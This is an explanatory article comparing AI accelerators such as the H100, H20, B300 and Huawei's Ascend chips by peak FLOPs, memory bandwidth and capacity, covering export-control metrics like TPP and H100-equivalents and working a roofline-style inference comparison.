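# Effective AI compute versus peak FLOPs in comparing and governing accelerators

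## What limits an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the huge number of multiplications and additions that a neural network requires. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which developed from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware.

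Buyers, analysts and governments usually compare AI chips by a single number, peak FLOPs, which is the highest rate at which a chip can do arithmetic. This number predicts performance fairly well for some jobs, but on others a chip with a lower peak can get more done because the chip with the higher peak runs short of another resource first. Which resource runs short depends on the job.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

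An accelerator moves numbers from memory to its arithmetic units, multiplies and adds them, and exchanges results with other chips. Each activity has its own speed limit, and memory size is also limited.

The numbers are mostly the model's weights (or parameters), the values it learned in training, and most of the work is multiplying large tables of them. The arithmetic units do a multiplication and an addition together, which counts as two floating-point operations. Each of the first Tensor Cores, the matrix units that Nvidia introduced in 2017, completed 64 of these pairs per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). A chip's peak throughput, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), is the number of operations each unit completes per cycle, multiplied by the number of units and the clock frequency. For Nvidia's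 H100, released in 2022, the peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers. Real programs fall short of this peak. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the usual ceiling at 80–85% of the advertised peak for the H100 and closer to 95% for TPUs.

A peak FLOPs figure means little without its precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Shorter formats represent numbers less exactly, but they use less memory and need simpler circuits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak throughput. Developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4 over the past decade, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

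A large model's weights are far too big to fit on the processor itself, so they sit beside it in stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of the package. HBM's capacity is the amount of data it holds, in gigabytes (GB), and its bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read or write that data, in terabytes per second (TB/s). An H100 has 80 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. Google's more recent Ironwood TPU has 192 GB and 7.38 TB/s, according to Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*.

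Large models need several chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can together read their own memories at 64 TB/s but exchange data with one another at only 14.4 TB/s, according to *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. A system's scale-up domain is the group of chips connected by its fastest links, which may be the eight chips of one server or, in Nvidia's larger systems, the 72 chips of a rack. Data leaving this group travels over a slower network. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that when a model is answering users, chips exchange small, frequent messages, so the delay on each message matters more than the link's bandwidth.

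### Training, prefill and decode

In training, the chips run large batches of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, often for weeks. A chip uses each weight it fetches from memory on thousands of pieces of text, so arithmetic tends to be the limit within a chip, though the chips must also keep exchanging updates.

Running a trained model is called inference, and in language models it has two stages. Both work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once, much as it does in training, so arithmetic speed is often the limit. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

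For every token (a word or fragment of a word) it generates, the chip has to read all the active weights, meaning those the model uses for that token. In many current models these are a small part of the total, because the weights are divided into many blocks ("experts") and only a few are used at a time. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, according to *AgentX*, a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). The chip uses each active weight for one multiplication and one addition, then doesn't need it again until the next token. So for each token, it reads 49 billion numbers to do about 98 billion operations.

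*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) reduced this problem to a formula that profiling tools still use. The attainable rate is the smaller of peak FLOP/s and memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a job performs per byte it moves from memory. When an H100 decodes for one user with 16-bit weights, it performs two operations for each two-byte weight. The intensity is therefore 1, and the attainable rate is 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one per cent of the chip's peak. The two limits are equal at the chip's ridge point, which is 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits jobs below that intensity, and arithmetic speed limits jobs above it. The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time. If the chip could not overlap them at all, the job would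 take at most twice as long.

Operators raise the intensity of decode by batching, which means processing many requests together so that each weight fetched serves all of them. Intensity rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests, and about 300 simultaneous requests would bring the H100 to its ridge point. This assumes that every request uses the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, different requests use different experts, so they share fewer of the weights fetched.

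Batching also does little to raise the arithmetic intensity of work on the KV cache, because each conversation has its own. The cache stores intermediate results for every token in the input and output so far, which spares the chip from recomputing them, but the chip must read them again at each decode step. How To Scale Your Model analyzes a similar multiplication, in which each request has its own matrix, and finds an intensity of about 2 regardless of batch size. This hardly matters for a short question to a chatbot, but it matters a great deal for AI agents, which carry long histories of files and commands from step to step. In the agent sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

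HBM capacity also affects speed, because caches have to fit in HBM to be read quickly. Nvidia's B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200. In the same tests, a B300 server had room in HBM for about 43 million tokens of cache, nearly twice the B200 server's roughly 22 million, presumably because the weights take up the same amount of memory on both. With 384 sessions running at once, the B300 server read 91% of its cacheable input from HBM. The B200 server, with only 196 sessions, read 73% from HBM and nearly 20% from slower memory.

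### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

Memory constrained older chips less because their arithmetic was slower relative to their memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each specification. FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, memory capacity every 3.29 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41 years. They used theoretical peaks throughout because a peak means the same thing for every chip and no benchmark covers the whole period. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, covered a wider range of devices and found slower growth in all three measures, but arithmetic speed still grew fastest and bandwidth slowest.

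| Doubling time in years | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all 102 GPUs (FP16) | 1.43 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best GPU of each year (FP16) | 1.32 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Epoch AI, earlier study | 2.3 | 4 | 4.1 |

The disagreement over arithmetic comes partly from how one treats Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues count them as a continuation of the earlier, ordinary units, on the grounds that buyers got the extra speed. They also use 32-bit speeds for chips made before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware. Both choices seem defensible, but they mean that the 1.43-year figure includes a large one-time gain from specialisation. Memory made a similar jump in 2016, when Nvidia adopted HBM and more than doubled the bandwidth of its data-centre chips.

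Dividing the FP16 speed trend by the bandwidth trend shows that speed per unit of bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year, which implies a doubling about every two and a half years. This ratio is the ridge point, so a job needs more and more operations per byte to keep a new chip busy. Williams and colleagues described a small case of this in 2009. AMD's Opteron X4 processor had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed of its predecessor but the same memory bandwidth, so programs that did one operation per byte or fewer could gain nothing from the upgrade.

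The trend does not hold for every generation. The B300's FP8 peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s suggests about 2,250 at FP16, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B300, have 8 TB/s of bandwidth. That puts the B300's FP16 ridge point at around 280, slightly below the H100's. Nvidia put much of its recent effort into lower precision instead, and the B300's FP4 peak is 14,000 TFLOP/s. The gap between compute and bandwidth also depends on the kind of arithmetic. Ma and Patterson illustrate it with 64-bit speed, which rose 80-fold on Nvidia GPUs from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold. But 64-bit arithmetic matters far more to scientific computing than to AI, and Nvidia has cut it back since 2022, so their comparison happens to end when 64-bit speed was at its highest.

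Two trends suggest that memory will keep lagging. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, as taller stacks became harder to make. The density of memory chips is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple in three to six years, but the current fourfold increase, which began in 2014, will take more than ten.

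### Three meanings of "good"

People may judge a chip by how much work it does, what that work costs, or what it lets its owner do that was impossible before. A chip can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

The amount of work a chip does is the most straightforward measure, provided the work is specified, for example as tokens per second from a named model at a speed users will accept. Much of public policy uses peak FLOP/s as a proxy. The US export-control measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), is a peak figure, and so are the H100-equivalents that analysts use to add up a company's or country's chips. Peak FLOP/s is a reasonable proxy for training and prefill, but it can be badly misleading for decode, and Ma and Patterson would rather designers scale memory bandwidth and capacity than arithmetic.

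Cost can change how chips rank. *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, and its partners, reports that the cheapest chip is rarely also the fastest. Cost comparisons also carry over any fault in the measure of work. Epoch AI notes that the price of Nvidia's flagship chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) to $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but that the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Bandwidth rose 4.6 times, from about 0.73 to 3.35 TB/s, while the price rose sixfold, so a dollar bought nearly a quarter less bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar did better across Nvidia's whole data-centre range, where Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it improved by 7.8% a year, against 40.8% for FP16 speed, though launch prices were among the hardest data for them to find.

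The uses a chip makes possible are harder to quantify because they often depend on thresholds. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and does not fit on one server with eight B200s. Even at four bits each, the weights would take 1.4 TB of the server's roughly 1.5 TB of memory, leaving almost no room for the KV cache. Operators can split the model across servers, but Quilici and colleagues report that a standard speed-up technique did not work with one common way of splitting until very recently, and that B200 performance was very poor until then. AMD's MI355X, which has 288 GB per chip compared with the B200's 192 GB, performed much better for a while.

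ChinaTalk applies the same thought to whole countries. It imagines two, each with 2 million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, with 300,000 of the newest concentrated in a handful of data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly old or weak and joined by slower links. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first could train the next generation of leading models, and that more chips would not close the gap. Its argument does not fully support that conclusion. For instance, it suggests that slow links could make training fail altogether because updates would arrive out of step. In the usual method, as the article also says, chips wait for one another's updates, so slow links mainly make training take longer. A training run may still be impractical if it would take years instead of months, and a total of H100-equivalents would not show this.

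## Putting peak figures on a common scale

An H100 can do 989 TFLOP/s at FP16, 1,979 at FP8, and 3,958 at FP8 if half the weights are zeros in the required pattern. All three figures are in circulation, so anyone comparing the H100 with another chip first has to make sure that both figures assume the same precision and sparsity.

### Reading a specification sheet

Peak figures should be compared at the precision the job will use. If that is unknown, FP16 is the safest choice, because nearly every AI chip supports it. Comparisons at 8 bits are less exact because chips may use different number formats. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, has no native FP8, and its 8-bit arithmetic works on whole numbers (INT8). Comparisons at 4 bits are often impossible because some chips have no 4-bit arithmetic, including Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, the H200 and the H20 made for China).

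Sparsity can double a figure. Since 2020 Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to skip work when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, and makers often advertise the speed that this allows. Few large language models have weights in that pattern, so the dense figure, which assumes no skipping, is the one to use. Qualcomm (2025), which designs AI processors for phones and other devices, quotes dense figures for this reason. Halving the sparse figure usually gives the dense one, but not always. Nvidia lists an eight-chip B300 server at 144,000 TFLOP/s of FP4 with sparsity, and the dense figure is 108,000 rather than 72,000. (People also call mixture-of-experts models "sparse", but the arithmetic inside each expert is dense.)

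A "chip" can mean one piece of silicon, called a die, or a package with two dies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI notes in the methodology of its chip-sales dataset that Huang was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million. Nvidia also counted dies when it announced its next rack, Rubin, as the NVL144, then switched to packages and renamed it the NVL72. The package is the more convenient unit because buyers pay by the package. Peak figures per package can still differ slightly, since Nvidia rates a Blackwell package 10% higher in its GB200 and GB300 systems than on its own.

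Link speeds can be similarly misleading, because some figures count both directions and others only one. Nvidia advertises 1.8 TB/s per Blackwell chip, which is 0.9 TB/s sent plus 0.9 TB/s received. The usual figure for the 910C, 0.4 TB/s, covers one direction only. Comparing the two directly makes Nvidia's links look 4.5 times as fast, when the true ratio is 2.25. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s for its newer Ascend 950 without saying whether that counts one direction or both. Epoch AI infers in its report on Huawei that this is a two-way total, because Huawei also describes it as 2.5 times the 910C's speed, which would make it 1 TB/s each way.

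### Total Processing Performance

Export regulators ran into the same problem of definition. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, introduced a measure that multiplied bits by TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. One commenter objected that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed, and replaced the measure with TPP, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

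TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the highest theoretical rate of multiply-accumulates (a multiplication and an addition done together), in trillions per second. The TPP formula multiplies it by 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The FLOP/s figure on a specification sheet normally includes that doubling already, so multiplying it by the bit length of the longer input gives TPP. If a chip supports several precisions, its TPP is the highest of the resulting values. Regulators use dense figures.

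An H100 does about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at FP8, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. At FP16 it does half as many on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is practically the same. As long as halving the bits doubles the speed, a chip's TPP does not depend on the format.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. This area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means fairly modern ones. The measure makes it harder to get round a limit on TPP by selling the same silicon in smaller pieces. The H100's die measures 814 mm², so its density is 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with most of its arithmetic speed removed, and its density is 2.9. Epoch AI puts the 910C at two dies of about 665 mm² each and the Ascend 950 at two of about 400 mm². The 950's TPP is more than a third lower than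 the 910C's, but its density is slightly higher, at about 10 compared with 9.5.

Neither measure includes memory. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept the definition of TPP and added a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

The table below gives dense peaks per package. Most of the Nvidia figures come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI. Power per package is the maximum draw of an eight-chip server divided by eight, so it includes a share of the server's processors and fans as well as the accelerator.

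| Chip | FP16 (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit (TFLOP/s or TOPS) | FP4 (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Server power per chip (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.28 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.28 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | n/a |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 192 | 8 | 1.79 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 288 | 8 | 1.89 |
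| Ascend 910C | 780–800 | 1,500–1,600 (INT8, assumed) | none | 12,480–12,800 | 128 | 3.2 | n/a |

The B300 is an exception to the rule that TPP is the same at every precision. Its FP4 peak, which some sources round to 14,000, is three times its FP8 peak, so its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits. The higher number counts, so the B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, although the two chips are equally fast at 8 and 16 bits.

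The 910C's figures are the least certain. Most sources give 800 TFLOP/s at FP16, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives 780, and IFP's statement that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C implies 750. Epoch AI found no published INT8 rating and assumes the chip runs INT8 at roughly twice its FP16 speed.

### Versions of the H100-equivalent

An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's peak as a multiple of the H100's, but people calculate it differently. In its chip-sales dataset, Epoch AI takes each chip's highest rating at 8 bits or more and divides it by the H100's 1,979. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method. Epoch AI's report on Huawei describes the measure as a ratio of TPPs, but a note in that report says to divide FP8 speed by 1,979 or, for the 910C, FP16 speed by 989.

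The choice between the two methods doesn't affect Huawei's total. Epoch AI expects the company to make 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Both methods convert these to about 880,000 H100e, the total Epoch AI reports, because each chip has the same TPP at every precision it supports. But the choice changes the B300's H100e rating considerably, and a third method, which compares each chip's fastest format with the H100's fastest, moves that rating further still.

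| H100e per chip | 8-bit ratio | TPP ratio | Fastest format of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

A B300 thus counts as between 2.3 and 6.8 H100s, while the ratings of Hopper chips stay the same. Comparisons between newer chips also change. Epoch AI's 6.75-fold gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 is a ratio of FP4 speeds, and at FP8 the gap is 4.5-fold. National comparisons change too. IFP's estimate of the American lead in computing power produced in 2026, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, is 21-fold if Blackwell chips are counted at FP8 and 49-fold if they are counted at FP4.

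Epoch AI calls the Ascend 950 Huawei's most powerful AI chip, but the older 910C has a higher H100e value in the table. The newer chip's advantages include native support for FP8 and FP4 and, in one version, faster memory. A measure that treats INT8 and FP8 alike and leaves out bandwidth reflects none of these except FP4 support, and that only where it counts FP4 at full value.

### When FP4 can stand in for FP8

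A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so rounding errors are much larger than at 8 bits. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, reduces these errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. Whether the extra speed is useful depends on the stage of work, and IFP's report covers each stage.

Decode usually gains nothing from 4-bit arithmetic, because its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits does help, since the chip then has half as many bytes to read as it would at 8 bits. But an H200 can also read 4-bit weights and then calculate at FP8, and the slower arithmetic barely slows it. With very large batches, arithmetic could become the limit, and then Blackwell's FP4 units would matter. The H200's ability to use 4-bit weights undermines part of Nvidia's claim that its GB200 is 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. Nvidia ran the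 GB200 on a 4-bit model and the H200 on an 8-bit one, so IFP halves the claimed speedup before adjusting for networks and prices.

Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, so FP4 can make it faster, but only if both numbers in each multiplication are in 4 bits. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS stores weights in 4 bits but does part of the calculation at higher precision, so a Blackwell chip has to use its slower 8-bit units. Using the B300's FP4 peak for that model would overstate the chip's arithmetic speed threefold.

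Training is the most demanding use of low-precision formats, because small errors can build up over a long run. Research from around 2024 found that 7 or 8 bits gave the best balance between speed and accuracy. Nvidia has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 without a significant loss of quality compared with FP8. This is encouraging, but leading models are much larger. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4. Industry experts told IFP that companies had not yet found a way to use Blackwell's extra FP4 speed for training, and most models were still trained at 16 bits.

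That evidence is a year old, and practice may well have changed, but past experience suggests that the change will be gradual. IFP cites an Epoch AI analysis in which earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely. Blackwell chips began shipping in late 2024, so if FP4 spreads at that pace, it would become common around 2028.

For now, it seems reasonable to use the 8-bit ratio by default. It also works for 16-bit training, because the Nvidia chips in the table all run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. An FP4 figure is a fair substitute if arithmetic speed limits the job, both inputs are in 4 bits, and the results are about as good as they would be at FP8. Someone comparing chips for a specific model can check these conditions, but someone adding up a country's chips can't and would do better to publish totals at both FP8 and FP4.

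### Why analysts keep using peaks

Before BIS adopted a new formula for computer performance in 2006, it considered alternatives to peak speed that included memory bandwidth or the speed of links between processors. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explains that the alternatives suggested since 1999 raised problems of definition or were more burdensome. The formula BIS chose, Adjusted Peak Performance, was still based on peak speeds.

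A peak is also easy to check. An outsider can compare it with the number of arithmetic units and the clock frequency, or run a large matrix multiplication to see whether the figure is plausible. Unlike measured throughput, a peak does not change with the software. Epoch AI cites tests of Nvidia's GB300 rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one inference program and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user. A regulator who relied on such tests would have to choose a program and repeat the tests whenever the programs improved, and a chip could cross a legal limit without any change to its hardware.

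Peaks are most informative for large training runs, and IFP accordingly compares chips by FP8 speed for training but by memory bandwidth for inference.

These advantages are weaker for chips whose makers publish little, such as the Siyuan 590 from the Chinese company Cambricon. Epoch AI uses a reported INT8 figure of 512 TOPS, which works out to 0.26 H100e. Other reports give 345 TFLOP/s at FP16, or 0.35 H100e. An analyst at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put the chip's TPP at 4,493, or 0.28 H100e. The highest estimate is about a third above the lowest, before any adjustment for memory or software.

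ChinaTalk counts the H20 at about 0.15 H100e but considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving models, because it has more memory and higher bandwidth. ChinaTalk accepts that FLOP/s leave out much of what makes a chip useful, and uses them for lack of anything better. Epoch AI has since published a possible alternative, the Inference Performance Index (November 2026), which also takes account of memory and communication between chips.

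### Are all operations alike?

Some critics argue that comparing FLOP/s across architectures means comparing different units. Their main example is RNGD, an accelerator from the South Korean company FuriosaAI. Its basic operation is the tensor contraction, which generalises matrix multiplication to tables with more than two dimensions. The critics claim that one FLOP of tensor contraction achieves more than one FLOP of ordinary matrix multiplication.

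Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-accumulates, or 2 × M × N × K operations, according to Nvidia's performance guide. Contracting a 32 × 128 × 64 table of numbers with a 64 × 256 matrix along the dimension of 64 takes 32 × 128 × 64 × 256 multiply-accumulates, or about 67 million. An ordinary GPU can treat the table as a matrix with 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and it then needs 4,096 × 64 × 256 multiply-accumulates, which is the same number.

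So the unit is still usable, at least for this kind of work, though chips may differ in how many bytes they move. A chip that handles the whole contraction at once may be able to keep more data close to the arithmetic units and reuse it more often. Dataflow chips, such as those of the American company SambaNova, aim for a similar benefit by passing results straight from one step to the next instead of writing them to memory in between. These designs can raise arithmetic intensity and bring a chip closer to its peak, which is a good reason not to judge them by peak alone. But achieving more of the peak doesn't show that a chip's operations are worth more.

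In its 2006 formula, BIS tried to correct for such differences by giving vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, a weight of 0.9 and other processors a weight of 0.3. Regulators could set similar weights for AI chips, but the right values would depend on the workload.

The objection is stronger for accuracy. PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought* explains that multiplying two FP8 numbers needs only small circuits, while adding up the results exactly needs much wider ones. The chip area and power needed for a multiply-accumulate therefore depend heavily on how many bits the chip keeps in the running total. A designer can save both by keeping fewer bits, and the specification sheet will still list the operation as FP8. So two chips with the same FP8 peak may differ in accuracy, and a user who needs the more accurate result may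 have to run the less accurate chip at a higher precision, where its peak is lower.

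## Finding which resource limits a workload

Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, but 19% more memory bandwidth and 20% more memory. Nvidia designed it for China when US export limits did not cover memory bandwidth, as Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. The H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100 on some jobs but is faster on others. A short calculation from the two specification sheets shows which chip is faster for a given job.

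### The steps

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, recommends that engineers do a calculation of this kind before they benchmark anything. It has five steps:

1. Describe the model (its size, number format and attention design) and the traffic (the length of inputs and outputs, the number of simultaneous requests, and the speed each user needs).
2. Count the operations and the bytes read from memory in one step. In decode, a step produces one token for every request in the batch. In prefill, it processes a whole prompt.
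3. Check that everything fits. The memory left after loading the weights, divided by the KV cache of one request, gives the largest possible batch.
4. Divide the operations by peak FLOP/s and the bytes by memory bandwidth. For several chips, also divide the data they exchange by the speed of their links.
5. Take the longest of these times. The resource it belongs to is the limit.

Like the roofline formula, the last step assumes perfect overlap. Liu also adds the times together, which gives the total time if nothing overlaps, and expects a well-run system to fall between the two figures. A system slower than the sum is losing time to something the calculation leaves out, such as gaps between operations.

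### One H20 against one H100

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights at FP8, the weights occupy 70 GB and each token needs 140 billion operations. If its cache has the same dimensions as that of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the cache stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of 80 layers. At one byte per number, that is 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 MB, per token.

The H20's ridge point is 296 ÷ 4.0, or 74 operations per byte. The H100's is 1,979 ÷ 3.35, or about 591. A job with an intensity between those two values is limited by arithmetic throughput on an H20 and by memory bandwidth on an H100.

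A chip decoding for one user reads all 70 GB for each token. The H20 can do this 57 times a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 48 times. The arithmetic for each token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H20 is faster because it has 19% more bandwidth.

The H100 is much faster at prefill. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs 1,400 trillion operations, which take the H20 4.7 seconds and the H100 0.7 seconds. Reading the weights takes only about 0.02 seconds. For a lone user with this prompt, the H20 starts answering four seconds later but then generates each token 3.4 milliseconds faster, so it finishes first only if the answer is longer than about 1,200 tokens.

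Memory capacity matters once there are more users. With 4,096 tokens of context, each request needs 0.67 GB of cache. After loading the weights, the H20 has 26 GB left, enough for 38 requests, and the H100 has 10 GB, enough for 14. When full, both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their memory, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second on either one. But the H20 serves more users at once, so it produces 2.7 times as many tokens in total.

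That ratio is sensitive to small changes in available memory, because the model barely fits on an H100. Real servers also need memory for intermediate results. If the operator sets aside 10% of each chip's memory for them, the H20 can hold 24 requests and the H100 only two, and the H20's lead grows to about twelvefold. In practice, an operator would use more than one H100.

### Eight of each

Pooling eight chips reverses the result because the chips share one copy of the weights, which leaves nearly all the extra memory for caches.

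| 70-billion-weight model, 4,096-token contexts | One H20 | One H100 | Eight H20s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches (GB) | 26 | 10 | 698 | 570 |
| Requests held | 38 | 14 | 1,040 | 849 |
| Time to read memory, per step (ms) | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.0 | 23.9 |
| Time for arithmetic, per step (ms) | 18.0 | 1.0 | 61.5 | 7.5 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 1,590 | 590 | 16,900 | 35,600 |
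| Tokens per second, each user | 42 | 42 | 16 | 42 |

The H100 group now produces 2.1 times as many tokens as the H20 group. The H20s reach their arithmetic limit at about 57 simultaneous requests, and beyond that, more requests slow each one down without increasing total output. The H100s' total output keeps rising, and it overtakes the H20s' when both groups are handling about 77 requests.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption of perfect overlap. With no overlap, the single H20's lead falls from 2.7-fold to 1.6-fold, and the H100 group's lead rises from 2.1-fold to 2.2-fold.

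### What the calculation leaves out

It ignores the arithmetic of attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. For this model, attention adds about 8% to the operations of decode at 4,096 tokens of context. In prefill, it adds about 9% at 10,000 tokens but nearly doubles the total at 100,000, because the model compares each new token with a longer history.

Communication is also missing, and it matters for the groups of eight, whose chips must exchange results in every layer. Its speed is hard to predict from specification sheets. On a cluster of H20s, Liu reached 81% of the advertised memory bandwidth and 89% of peak FP8 speed, but only 43 GB/s on a common type of exchange over a network rated at 100 GB/s.

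The largest errors may come from small delays that add up. *RPU* (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at FP8 on four H100s, with 32 requests at a time, and measured only 32% of peak memory bandwidth during decode. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model with a single user. The H100 reached 27% of its peak bandwidth, while Nvidia's L4, a much slower chip, reached 79%. Part of the loss on the H100 was time spent launching each operation, which matters more when the operations are short.

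The calculation occasionally ranks two chips in the wrong order. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that Nvidia's L40S decoded faster than the H100 on a small model using 32-bit arithmetic, although the L40S has less than half the bandwidth. The matrix multiplications were too small to fill the H100's many arithmetic units, except in one very wide layer, where the H100 was faster.

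So the token rates above are upper limits. The comparison between the H20 and H100 is more reliable than the rates, because the two chips share a die design and software and should have similar delays. But an extra 10 milliseconds per step on both chips would still cut the H20's single-user lead from 19% to about 12%.

### The claim that the H20 is 20% faster

*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported, before mass production had begun, that a new Nvidia chip for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. *Ban the H20* (Somala) later said the H20 had 20% more tokens per second at its peak and 25% less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes". An IFP report urging the US government to stop H20 exports called the chip 20% faster at inference without mentioning batch size.

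The 20% is very close to the 19% advantage in bandwidth (4.0 ÷ 3.35), so it is plausible for decode with few users. However, bandwidth alone would shorten the delay between tokens by 16%, not 25%. The claim also holds only if both systems serve the same number of requests, and if either prompts are short or other chips handle the prefill. For the 70-billion-weight model on eight chips, the full 19% lead would last up to about 57 requests at 4,096 tokens of context.

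The 20% figure is misleading as a general claim about inference because it can be wrong in either direction outside those conditions. The H20's lead is larger than 20% when the H100 has little memory left for caches, but the H100 is well ahead in prefill and in busy services.

### Mixture-of-experts models and attention designs

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of operations depends on the active weights, but all the weights must fit in memory. The bytes read per step fall somewhere in between. If each token uses k of E experts at random, a batch of B tokens uses this fraction of them:

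1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Liu calculates that if a model routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts. The chips therefore read almost all the weights, but each expert processes only two tokens on average.

Mixture-of-experts models therefore need much larger batches before arithmetic becomes the limit. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese AI company StepFun, gives a formula for this threshold in the expert layers. For a dense model with 8-bit weights, the threshold is 37 requests on an H20 and about 295 on an H800. The H800 is an earlier chip for China with the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but slower links between chips. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts plus a shared one, the thresholds rise to about 1,050 and 8,400. By this measure alone, mixture-of-experts models suit the H20 well.

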